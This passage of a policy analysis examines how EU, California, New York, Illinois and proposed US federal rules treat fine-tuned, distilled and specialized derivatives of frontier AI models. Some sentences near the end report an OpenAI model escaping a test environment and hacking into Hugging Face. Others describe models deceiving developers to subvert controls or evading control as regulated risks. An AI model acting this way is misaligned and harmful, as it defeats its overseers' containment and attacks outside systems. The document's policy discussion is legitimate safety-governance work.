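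Pistillo and Villalobos also worry that a company might train a teacher above the threshold, keep it secret and sell only a smaller student. They note that this would work only if regulators failed to check models that companies use internally. The EU's guidelines now partly address this concern, because the European Commission regards a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential for providing a product or service to others. Generating training data for a commercial student might qualify, though the Commission does not give that example.

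Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning compute towards a threshold once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run or several. They derive the 15% figure from a known relationship between compute and performance, in which 14.4% more compute reduces a model's prediction error by about 2%, roughly the smallest improvement they consider statistically reliable. Adding up successive runs would help with models that several companies modify in turn, a case the EU's one-third test does not address.

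But the 15% threshold tracks only general improvement. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite work in which 0.1% to 1% of the original compute drastically improved performance on some tasks. Training R1's 32-billion-parameter student took even less, and the s1 team used less still, so both would fall far below 15%.

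## California: from SB 1047's derivative clause to SB 53's cumulative compute

California's legislature has passed two bills on the largest AI models that treat derivatives differently. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required the original developer to take reasonable care against what others could make from its model. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no such duty. It counts the compute used for later fine-tuning together with that of the original training run, but leaves unclear whether a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on duties of its own.

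Both bills start at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

### How SB 1047 defined a derivative

State Senator Scott Wiener's bill regulated the developers of "covered models". The final text, reproduced in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^26 operations cost only about $70 million, so a model would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach the cost threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a June analysis of the bill, describes such models as "not yet known to exist".

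If someone fine-tuned a covered model, the amount of computation decided who was responsible:

- Fine-tuning with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, produced a new covered model. The fine-tuner became its developer, with the full set of duties.
- Fine-tuning below that line was meant to produce a "covered model derivative". The fine-tuner had no duties, and the original developer had to take the derivative into account.

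A derivative could also be an unmodified copy, a copy changed in some way other than fine-tuning, or a copy combined with other software. The bill could therefore have covered a tool like the WormGPT version that ran on Grok without changing its weights, if that Grok model had been large enough. A distilled student would not have been a derivative, because it is not a copy of its teacher.

The threshold for fine-tuning was a fixed number of operations, unlike the EU's threshold of one-third of the base model's training compute. For a base model trained with 10^26 operations, California's threshold was 30% of the training compute, close to the EU's third. For one trained with 5 × 10^26 operations, it was only 6%, so a fine-tuner would have become responsible with much less compute in California than in the EU.

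### What the original developer would have owed

Before training a covered model, a developer had to write a safety protocol that described how it would test for risks from later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from doing so. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that either would cause such harm.

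Suppose a firm spent $350,000 turning a base model of 5 × 10^26 FLOP into a biology specialist, using 0.1% of the original compute. The firm would have had no duties under SB 1047, but the base model's developer would have had to consider this kind of modification before release. The EU places a similar duty on providers of models with systemic risk. SB 1047 would in effect have required experiments like OpenAI's on gpt-oss, though gpt-oss is far too small for the bill to have covered it.

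The final wording was flawed because it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At Heim and Koessler's price, only runs costing between $10 million and $21 million qualified. Read literally, the definition excluded the $350,000 specialist and nearly every other fine-tuned model. If the price of computing had more than halved, no fine-tuned model could have met both conditions.

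This was almost certainly a mistake. The June 2024 version had no minimum cost for fine-tuning, and the later amendment seems to have added the same words to the definitions of covered model and derivative. Most people, including the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Guide to SB 1047*, understood the final bill to make the original developer responsible for fine-tunes costing less than $10 million. A court might have agreed, since the required protocol had to deal with fine-tuning of any size. But a developer facing a penalty would have relied on the literal text.

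### The objections from open-weight developers

According to *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, early versions of the bill placed all the requirements for a derivative on the original developer. Open-weight developers had good reason to worry, because they might have had to answer for a model that someone else had heavily retrained. By June 2024, the bill shifted responsibility to the fine-tuner once fine-tuning reached 3 × 10^25 operations. The later $10 million condition meant that falling computing prices would not gradually bring small firms under the bill.

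The bill also required developers to be able to shut their models down. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* recounts that critics called this technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The Assembly committee replied that the requirement covered only models a developer itself controlled, so a downloaded model would contain no kill switch. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which describes the August 2024 text, confirms that the requirement did not cover copies of open weights held by other people.

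Another amendment changed the standard of care. The June version required a developer's protocol to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model or derivative posing an unreasonable risk, while the final text required "reasonable care". The change matters for open weights because a developer can take care before releasing them but can hardly give assurances about what other people will do with them afterwards.

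The final text also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's release did not cause or materially enable. According to the summary, judges would often have asked whether the attacker could have done the same thing without the developer's model.

These changes addressed the objection about shutdown but only partly addressed the one about derivatives. The duties to prevent critical harm and to withhold a model that posed an unreasonable risk extended beyond copies under the developer's control. Because fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's refusals, the developer of a very capable model might have been unable to publish its weights legally. The bill's supporters presumably found this acceptable, since the ban applied only where the risk of catastrophe was unreasonable. But a court could later decide that a company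 whose business depended on open weights should never have released its main product.

### The veto

In his veto message, quoted at length in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Newsom objected mainly to SB 1047's scope. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be "equally or even more dangerous". He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and for applying strict standards to basic functions if a large model performed them.

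His point about specialized models was fair. SB 1047 would have addressed those made from a covered model, through the original developer's duties, but not those made from a smaller model. It would not have covered Foundation-Sec-8B, Evo 2 or DeepSeek's distilled models. But his message included no proposal for covering them, and he asked instead for a framework based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing.

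Newsom then commissioned a working group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. In its June 2025 report, the group warned against relying on a single threshold for every purpose. It cited the EU, where regulators can also consider a model's capabilities, number of users and other measures.

SB 53 took up many of the group's ideas on transparency but kept compute as the only test of which models it covers. Late amendments narrowed it further by removing foundation models below the compute threshold and raising the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million. The bill therefore does not cover the smaller, specialized models cited in the veto of SB 1047. In its findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic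 risks, but it leaves these to future legislation.

### SB 53's definitions

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Four definitions decide whom it covers:

- A *foundation model* is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. It must meet all three conditions.
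- A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations.
- A *frontier developer* is a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model, and who has used or intends to use enough computing power to meet that threshold.
- A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

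The revenue line decides which duties apply:

| Subject | Other frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report for each new model | Contact details, release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators |
| Framework for managing catastrophic risk | None | Must publish one, follow it and review it every year |
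| Risks from internal use | None | Regular summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The same |
| Whistleblowers | Must not retaliate, and must tell employees their rights | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None in the Act | Up to $1 million per violation |

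National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) likewise describes these civil penalties only for large frontier developers. An employee can sue a smaller developer for retaliation, but the Act itself sets no fine for a smaller developer that fails to publish its transparency report.

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and then to do what they said they would do. It does not prohibit companies from releasing dangerous models. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts SB 53 with SB 1047, which would have required developers to take steps against downstream misuse. In the firm's reading, SB 53 imposes no downstream liability on developers.

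### Whose compute counts?

The Act's 10^26 figure includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This clearly stops a company from treating each stage of its work as a separate model. If OpenAI pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then used 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, and the result would be a frontier model.

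The sentence is harder to apply when the preceding model belongs to someone else, because it does not say that the developer must have made that model. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (2025), Justin Curl, a law student who advises New Mexico's attorney general on technology, asks whether a firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model must include the compute used to pre-train it. He answers that the statute "seems to say yes".

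*More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the final vote, takes the opposite view. It relies on the definition of a frontier developer, which depends on how much computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". The post reasons that a firm that downloads a model has used only the computing power for its own fine-tuning, and concludes that firms that customise other people's models have no duties. A reader objected in the comments, citing the sentence about cumulative compute and asking why the original training run would not count.

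Lawyers' summaries have not settled this. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) says that the count includes later modifications "applied to the model", without saying by whom. Glassman, in *California’s SB 53*, writes that the Act targets large companies that train, fine-tune or deploy a frontier model. This description is too broad, at least for companies that only deploy such a model, because the definition requires a developer to have trained or begun training a model.

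The two provisions can be reconciled because the sentence on cumulative compute determines whether a model is a frontier model, while the definition of a frontier developer determines whether a person has duties. On this reading, a small fine-tune of a frontier model would still be a frontier model, but the firm that made it would not be a frontier developer.

Other parts of the record support this interpretation. The Assembly committee described a frontier developer as someone who trains or plans to train a frontier model and has access to the compute required. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also told the state to review the definition so that it applies to developers "who are themselves at the frontier".

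The argument is good but not conclusive. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the technical specifications for a frontier model, which include the original training run. A court could decide that anyone who trains a frontier model further meets those specifications. It could also read "intends to use" as covering companies that have started a large run but not finished it. That reading would give the phrase about the person's own computing power a purpose without excluding fine-tuners.

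No agency can settle the question by regulation. The Act allows the California Department of Technology only to make recommendations to the legislature, though Curl writes that the department can update the definition. The attorney general, who alone can sue for the civil penalties, could explain how he reads the law, but a court would not have to agree.

### A small firm fine-tunes a frontier model

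Suppose a firm with $20 million in revenue takes a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it for virology with another 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The resulting model's total compute is just over 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so it is still a frontier model if it remains general enough to be a foundation model.

If only the firm's own compute counts, the firm has used one two-hundredth of the threshold and has no duties. If the base model's compute counts too, the firm becomes a frontier developer and would have to publish a short transparency report, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers.

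The dispute over inherited compute matters less for small firms than it first appears, because only large frontier developers must assess catastrophic risk. Whichever interpretation is right, a small firm would not have to test whether its model could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The report would have to state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, which would at least let the public know that the model existed.

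In 2025, few models were large enough to raise the question. *SB 53 FAQs*, written about an earlier draft, says that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained models above the threshold. More developers have probably crossed it since. If a developer based abroad publishes the weights of such a model, California may find it hard to enforce the Act against it, and whether a local fine-tuner has duties would then matter more.

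### A large firm fine-tunes a much smaller model

Cisco's revenue is far above $500 million, but revenue alone does not make it a large frontier developer. Foundation-Sec-8B took only about 0.7% of the Act's compute threshold, even counting the training behind its Llama weights, so the Act doesn't cover the model. At Heim and Koessler's price, Cisco would have had to spend nearly $70 million on computing to turn Llama 3.1 8B into a frontier model, about as much as training one from scratch would cost.

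The result is the same for a company that is already a large frontier developer because of another model. The company's main duties concern its frontier models, so OpenAI could release a biology version of gpt-oss-120b without publishing a transparency report under SB 53. The Act encourages companies to report critical safety incidents involving smaller models but does not require them to. Its whistleblower rules are wider because they refer to risks from a frontier developer's *foundation* models. An OpenAI employee responsible for addressing such risks could therefore be protected when reporting a catastrophic danger from the biology version.

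The outcome is less certain when the base model is close to the threshold or its compute is unknown. Suppose the original developer used 9.9 × 10^25 operations and a large retailer spends about $1 million to add another 1.5%, bringing the total above the 10^26 threshold. The original developer has not trained a frontier model. If inherited compute counts, the retailer becomes a large frontier developer and must publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risk. Otherwise, nobody has duties for the new model.

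Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen models extensively. Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used to train them. If Airbnb fine-tuned a Qwen model for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer without being able to find out. The EU has a fallback figure for modifiers who cannot learn or estimate the base model's compute, but SB 53 has none.

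Curl also warns that if inherited compute does not count, companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could offer products at or near the frontier by fine-tuning open-weight models, with little oversight. *More on SB 53* predicts that large companies will generally license a base model and customise it, and that California will eventually try to regulate them too.

### When the specialist is no longer a foundation model

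Under SB 53, a model must be a foundation model to count as a frontier model, however much compute went into it. SB 1047 covered any AI model above its thresholds, whether or not it was general-purpose.

Most specialized models made from language models would probably still meet two of the three conditions. Their base models were trained on broad data, which would satisfy the first unless a court considered only the fine-tuning data. They also usually remain adaptable, since someone could fine-tune them again for another task.

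The condition that a model must be "designed for generality of output" is harder to apply. The EU test depends on what a model can competently do, but the word "designed" gives a Californian developer a better argument that a specialized model is not covered. A company that built a tool only for finding software vulnerabilities could argue that it did not design the tool for general output, even if the tool could still write essays. Because the Act does not specify whose design counts, the state could reply that the base model's designers wanted generality and the fine-tuner kept it.

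If an outside firm's specialist model is too narrow to be a frontier model, the firm is not a frontier developer and has no duties under the Act, even if inherited compute counts toward the threshold. A model that could only help design pathogens would therefore be outside the Act.

The original developer might still have to report a narrow version that it makes itself. It must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Those words do not require the modified version to be a frontier model itself, so a court could apply them to a specialized model that a frontier developer made from its own frontier model, even if the specialized model was no longer general-purpose.

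These questions don't arise when a developer trains a distilled student from random weights, because there is no preceding model to modify. The student in the earlier example used about a thousandth of the threshold compute, although its teacher was well above the threshold. SB 53 does not mention the teacher's compute or the compute used to write the training examples. Curl suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute, but concedes that it would be difficult to trace.

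### Must the original developer report what others change?

*More on SB 53* also pointed out that the bill did not specify who had to have made a "substantially modified version" of a model. The post warned that if an unrelated firm altered a model, the original developer might have to publish a new transparency report or face a fine. The developer might not know about the change, and if the model had open weights, the modifier could be anonymous. The post proposed adding a sentence stating that modifications by unaffiliated third parties create no new duties for the original developer.

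The legislature did not add that sentence, but the Act probably has the same effect without it. The duty arises when a frontier developer *deploys* a modified version, which means making it available to a third party. If a stranger downloads a model, retrains it and publishes the result, the stranger, not the original developer, has made the new version available. The Act also requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide when their own models have changed enough to need a new report.

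Fine-tuning through the original developer's online service is a harder case. It looks much more like deployment, because the developer runs the training, keeps the weights and gives the customer access to the modified model. A developer with thousands of such customers would have a strong incentive to argue that few of their modifications are substantial, and SB 53 does not define "substantial". The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, includes a test of substantial modification.

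The original developer's general duties may still partly cover derivatives made by others. Under the Act, deploying a model includes making it available for modification, and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that can arise from deployment. A large frontier developer that publishes a frontier model's weights should therefore consider hostile fine-tuning when it assesses catastrophic risk. It must publish a summary of that assessment, but the Act does not prescribe a test such as OpenAI's.

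It is also unclear whether a developer must report an incident involving someone else's derivative. The duty covers incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". An attack using a derivative might pertain to the original model, especially if the attack caused the kind of catastrophe the Act describes. But another category of incident, the unauthorised modification of a model's weights, would seldom apply to open weights, because the developer usually lets anyone modify them.

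### Reviewing the definitions

Every year, the Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The Assembly committee wrote that the department could go beyond compute and revenue and propose criteria based on what models can do.

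The Act makes that difficult by requiring the California Department of Technology to consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will apply, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page repeats these factors. Compute does well on all of them, but a test of whether a specialized model gives dangerous help with virology does badly because developers can run it only after training the model. The factors also count against making fine-tuners include a base model's compute when its developer has not disclosed the figure.

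Curl proposes a compromise in which the state would count a model's cumulative compute but define frontier developers as only those companies with a substantial AI development business. The definition would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. This would spare companies that fine-tune a large model for ordinary purposes. It would do less about specialized hazardous models, because a biology start-up might not count as an AI business, and would have only light duties if it did.

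The state could help more by requiring the original developers of frontier models to test foreseeable modifications before publishing the weights, as SB 1047 would have done. The state would then not need to find every fine-tuner. The requirement would still not cover specialized models made from models trained with less than 10^26 operations, unless the legislature also lowered the threshold or let the state designate particular models, as the European Commission can.

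Calls to strengthen the law have since focused mainly on other concerns. After one of its models escaped a test environment in 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to require better cybersecurity and more monitoring during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. On 18 November 2026, Newsom published recommendations from a group of experts. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they include minimum safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout development, and limits on AI systems that design their own successors. None of the proposals it lists concerns fine-tuned models or the 10^26 threshold.

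The recommendations would, however, bring back a form of SB 1047's shutdown requirement. Companies would have to prepare ways to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If the legislature adopts this, it will again have to decide what to require of a developer whose model others have downloaded and changed.

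## New York's dropped distillation clause and the Illinois law

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if training it cost more than $5 million in compute. The state removed this clause in March 2026, and the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted a similar law in July 2026, which has no distillation clause in its definitions but requires yearly outside audits of the largest developers.

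The distillation clause would have missed almost every cheap specialized model. The amendment also removed a requirement that large developers plan tests of how others could modify their models. For specialized models, losing that requirement probably matters more than losing the clause.

### How the clause worked

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text passed in June, gave two ways for a model to count as a frontier model:

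- Its training used more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million.
- Its developer produced it by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model of the first kind, at a compute cost above $5 million.

The Act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller model "with similar or equivalent capabilities". This is narrower than the usual meaning. Toner's (2026) definition in testimony to the US Senate, for example, does not require the smaller model to have capabilities similar to the larger one's.

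The word "supervised" might have excluded reinforcement-learning methods such as kickstarting. The word "smaller" would have excluded students as large as their teachers, and it would have been hard to apply to closed models because developers rarely disclose the size of those models. The teacher also had to exceed 10^26 training operations, so the clause would not have covered models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

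The bill contained no explanation of the clause. *NY State Has a New Frontier Model Bill*, a post by a supporter, called the coverage of distilled models the biggest difference from earlier bills like SB 1047. The clause probably exists because a distilled model can have much of a frontier model's ability while using far less compute than the threshold. In comments on California's policy, LawAI, a legal research institute, listed distillation among the reasons that models below a compute threshold may deserve regulation.

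Only a "large developer" had duties under the Act, meaning a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Any company that had trained an original frontier model met this test automatically, because that model alone had cost more than $100 million. The distillation clause would therefore have applied mainly to the smaller models that such companies distil from their own flagship models. A company that only distilled other people's models would have had to spend over $100 million on compute to qualify, for example by training 15 distilled models at $7 million each.

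In an October 2025 chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, Gluck likewise notes that the distillation clause extended the Act to smaller models, while the cost threshold narrowed the range of developers covered.

The version the New York State Senate printed in March 2025 set no minimum training cost for a student model. A company that was already a large developer would have needed a safety protocol even for a student model that cost a few hundred dollars to train. The legislature had added a minimum by June.

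The AI Alliance, which campaigned against the bill on behalf of open-source developers, objected that a developer would have to assess and reduce every potential risk of any smaller model distilled from its own, which it called impossible. The June text required less. A large developer had to describe how it would test whether others could use its model to create another *frontier* model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, so small distilled models did not count. The objection fits the March version better, because that text referred to any *foundation* model.

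### A specialist the clause would have missed

Suppose a company takes Llama 3.1 8B and trains it on 10 billion tokens of virology answers from a frontier model. The training takes:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^10 = 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP

At the chip price Heim and Koessler assumed, this costs about $340, or roughly 1/15,000 of the clause's minimum. The Act used average published cloud prices, which may be several times higher, but the cost would still be well under the minimum. The cost of generating the answers did not count, because the Act's definition of compute cost covered only the final training run. Even if the company had to add the cost of Llama's original training, about $500,000, the total would be far below $5 million.

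The company would also have a good argument that its model lacked "similar or equivalent capabilities". The specialized model might match its teacher in virology but be much worse at programming, law and most other subjects. The state could reply that only the dangerous capabilities matter. But the definition compared the two models without mentioning any field, so the company's reading is more natural. The Act also gave no measure of similarity, so a court would have had little guidance on how large a gap between the two models was acceptable.

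Even if the specialized model had counted as a frontier model, the company would have had no duties unless it had also spent over $100 million on frontier models.

At the same chip price, $5 million buys about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. The clause was suited to distilled models of that size, which a company might sell as a cheaper alternative to its flagship, but poorly suited to narrow models, which need much less training.

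### How New York removed the clause

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would soon amend it. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity". She also wanted New York's rules to match California's. According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), lawmakers introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

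The amending statute, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the entire article that the 2025 Act added and replaces it with a new one. The statute adopts California's definition of a frontier model and does not contain the word "distillation".

Neither of Hochul's reasons mentions distillation specifically. The clause seems to have disappeared because New York adopted California's definitions, which never included such a clause. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists three changes made by the amendment (a revenue threshold, lower penalties and a later start) but not the removal of the distillation clause.

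Some legal guides still describe the clause as part of the law. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), by the law firm Jones Walker, advises companies with over $500 million in revenue that distilling a frontier model could bring them under the Act. The Act never contained both provisions, because the 2025 text had no revenue threshold and the amended text has no distillation clause. The article appeared on 2 January, before lawmakers had introduced the amendment, so its description of the final text was a prediction. It also says the signed Act requires an annual audit, which the legislature had dropped by June 2025.

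The start date has caused similar confusion. The law firm Alston & Bird gives 19 March 2026, which was correct under the original text. Eight days after that date, Hochul signed the amendment, which postponed the start to 2027. On a literal reading, the original Act, including the distillation clause, was therefore in force for those eight days.

### What else the amendment changed

| Subject | March 2025 bill | June 2025 text | Amended Act |
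|---|---|---|---|
| Students of a frontier model | Covered at any cost | Covered above $5 million | No special rule |
| Compute for later fine-tuning | No specific rule | No specific rule | Counts with the original training |
| Planned tests for dangerous modification | Required | Required | Not specifically required |
| Release that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Banned | Not banned |
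| Yearly outside audit | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

The third row matters most for specialized models. Under the June text, a large developer's safety protocol had to describe in detail how it would test whether others could misuse or modify its model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. This requirement applied regardless of how much the modifier spent, so it would have covered a modification costing a few hundred dollars. It would have pushed frontier developers towards experiments like OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss.

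The June text also limited a developer's responsibility for harm inflicted by someone else. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented the harm. The developer of an open-weight model might have argued that no particular misuse was probable.

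Under the amended Act, as in California, a careful developer would still consider hostile fine-tuning when assessing catastrophic risk, but can decide whether and how to test for it.

The amendment improved the treatment of fine-tuning in one respect. The 2025 text did not address whether fine-tuning compute should be added to the original total. New York now uses California's sentence on cumulative compute, which addresses this but leaves it unclear whether a firm that fine-tunes someone else's model must count the original developer's compute.

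A distilled model is now a frontier model only if it meets the ordinary compute test. Suppose a frontier company trains a general-purpose student model from random weights on its flagship's outputs, spending $20 million, which buys about 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Under the June text, the student would have been a frontier model if its capabilities were similar to the flagship's. Under the amended Act, it is below the compute threshold, so the company need not publish a transparency report for it.

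### Who can fill the gaps in New York

In a January 2026 version of the chart, Gluck describes the amended Act's scope as identical to that of SB 53, apart from two qualifications. The Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts universities' academic research. The first qualification excludes few widely available models. The second could exempt a New York university that makes a hazardous derivative for research, even if the model is large enough to fall within the Act's scope.

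New York also gives regulators more power than California does. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and can adopt rules to implement it. The office could try to settle by rule whether a fine-tuner must count inherited compute, which no California agency can do. A company could challenge such a rule in court for departing from the statute's definitions.

The office can also consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency. It could use this power to ask frontier developers whether they test their models for hostile fine-tuning, or what they know about models distilled from them. It probably could not impose duties on the developer of a small student model, because the Act applies only to frontier models. From 2028, the office must publish an annual report, which can recommend changes to the Act, such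 as a new rule on distillation.

### Illinois' SB 315

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but its requirements for a published framework and an annual audit begin on 1 January 2028.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definitions of foundation model, frontier model and large frontier developer as California and New York. The definitions include California's sentence on cumulative compute but do not mention distillation.

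Illinois defines a frontier developer slightly differently from California and New York. It covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for one. California and New York refer more explicitly to the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", and this wording is the best argument that a small fine-tuner has no duties. The argument is a little weaker in Illinois, but a court could reach the same result because the Illinois wording still seems to connect the computing power to the person's own training.

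If a court counted inherited compute, a small firm that fine-tuned a frontier model would have much the same light duties as in California. It would not need an audit, because only large frontier developers must have one.

The question will affect more firms as more models pass 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed the threshold now, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

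### Would the audits examine derivatives?

Morrison Foerster calls the Illinois audits safety audits of frontier models, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls them compliance audits. The second description is more accurate, because an independent auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the section of the Act on frameworks, transparency reports and related duties. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, but the Act does not require the auditor to test any model.

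The audits could still cover some derivatives. An auditor could check whether a developer's specialized edition of a frontier model was modified enough to need its own transparency report. The developer must also follow its own framework, so if it promises there to fine-tune each model for biology and cyber operations before releasing the weights, the auditor, who has access to unredacted documents, can check that it did.

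If the framework contains no such promise, the auditor has much less to check. The Act requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, but hostile modification is not one of them. An auditor might criticise the omission when reviewing how the developer assesses catastrophic risk, though the developer could answer that the Act does not prescribe a method.

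New York's March 2025 bill would have given auditors more to examine than the Illinois law does. Both texts call for an annual audit in very similar wording, but only the bill expressly required a plan to test for dangerous modifications and for the creation of other models.

The audits largely do not cover models made by outsiders. The Act gives an auditor of the original developer no right to inspect an outsider's fine-tuned copy. The developer of a small model distilled from a frontier model is not audited unless it is a large company, and even then the audit concerns the company's duties for frontier models. Like California, Illinois encourages but does not require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents involving smaller foundation models.

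## The FRONTIER Act's test of substantial modification

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require a frontier developer to publish a report whenever it deployed a frontier model with a "substantial modification". The definition sets no minimum amount of compute, so it could cover a specialized model that the original developer made with 0.1% of the base model's training compute. It probably would not cover the same model if an unrelated small firm made it.

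The bill would also override the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws. By early December 2026 it had not become law, and one of its two lead sponsors was planning a rewrite.

### Whom the bill covers

The 22 July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) takes much of its wording from California's law. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. As in California's law, the total includes operations used in the original training run and in later changes such as fine-tuning.

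A frontier developer is an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model using enough computing power to meet that threshold. Its duties depend on its revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of its affiliates:

| Developer | Revenue and AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Transparency reports; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
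| Large frontier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | The same, plus a published framework for catastrophic risk, registration and a yearly outside audit |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | The same, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

Even the smallest frontier developer could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. California's law sets no such penalty for smaller developers.

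### What counts as substantial

The bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that "necessitates for such model an assessment of catastrophic risk". Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing the model's weights and adding a new feature.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

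The definition of substantial modification concerns deployment, so it is unclear whether retraining a model's weights is enough to qualify. A developer could argue that a virology edition offered through the same service as the original is deployed in the same way. But the definition of a frontier model refers to fine-tuning "or other substantial modification", which implies that fine-tuning is one kind of substantial modification. New expertise in virology could also count as a new feature.

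A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to issue criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days of enactment. The bill does not specify what these criteria should measure, so they could rely on test results, a list of risky changes or a compute fraction. The duty to publish transparency reports has no delayed start, so developers might have to apply the definition for months without any criteria.

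The bill uses the phrase "materially increased catastrophic risk" in its definition of a critical safety incident. One kind of incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls, in a way that demonstrates such an increase in risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it does not count. This provision determines when a developer must report an incident, not whether a modification is substantial.

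### Measuring risk instead of compute

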